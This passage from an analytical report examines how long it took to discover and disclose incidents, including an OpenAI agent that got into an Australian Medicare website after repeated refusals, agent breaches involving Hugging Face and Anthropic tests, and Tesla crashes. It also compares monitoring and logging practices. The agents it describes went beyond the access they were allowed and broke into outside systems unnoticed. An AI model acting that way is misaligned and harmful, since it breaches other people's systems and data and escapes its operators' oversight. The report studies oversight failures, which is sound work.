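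The notice then took longer to reach anyone who could act on it. OpenAI had emailed it to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed it there about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials did not hear about the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email.

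It was reasonable for OpenAI to do some checking before notifying Services Australia, because a false report would waste the agency's time, but four weeks is hard to justify. OpenAI could have sent the date, the website and a warning that its findings were provisional. Services Australia could then have protected its server logs from routine deletion. Those logs are the main independent check on OpenAI's account of what the agent opened.

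The Australian government also had a chance to notice the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the website had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. Either nobody acted on the website's logs of those refusals, or the website didn't log them, in which case Australia may have no independent evidence of how the agent got in. The agent also contacted three other government websites, but it appears to have accessed only public information there, in the normal way.

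### Discovery delays

The table compares how long the affected people or organisations waited. For the software agents, "discovery" means the point when the operator knew that its agents had reached someone else's systems.

| Case | Setting | From event to discovery | From discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Supervised road test | None | Nearly 20 months until the main documents were public |
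| Key Largo | Customer's use | None for the crash | Years of dispute over the crash data |
| Hugging Face | Internal test | 9 days | Same day |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Tests with an outside partner | Up to 4 months | 3 days |
| AISI | Internal test | About 3 days at most | 7 days, to the public |
| Medicare | Internal test | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |

The essential evidence existed in all six cases, and a failure to record was not the main problem in any of them. METR's team had to work with missing times and small gaps in the transcripts, and the Medicare website may have lacked useful logs, but recording more would have done little to shorten most of the delays.

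More often, organisations failed to look at the records they had. Anthropic had the April transcripts for months before it searched them, and OpenAI had the records of the Medicare run for weeks. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff had looked at some of the evidence without recognising its importance. Organisations with this problem need more monitoring and a rule about who can stop a test. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that its new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

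The Medicare case was also a failure to disclose, because OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks before it told the agency. More monitoring would not have shortened that delay, though a contractual or legal deadline might have. Key Largo is harder to classify because the victims say Tesla withheld the data, while Tesla says it could not find a file it had received. A company can guard against the second problem by regularly asking staff to retrieve the records of a trip chosen by someone outside the team.

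These cases probably make recording look more effective than it is. A fatal crash becomes public whether or not the car kept a log, but three of the four agent cases became known largely because the operator had kept records that someone could search or compare. If an agent broke into a system without leaving a usable record, and the victim noticed nothing, the incident would not appear in this table.
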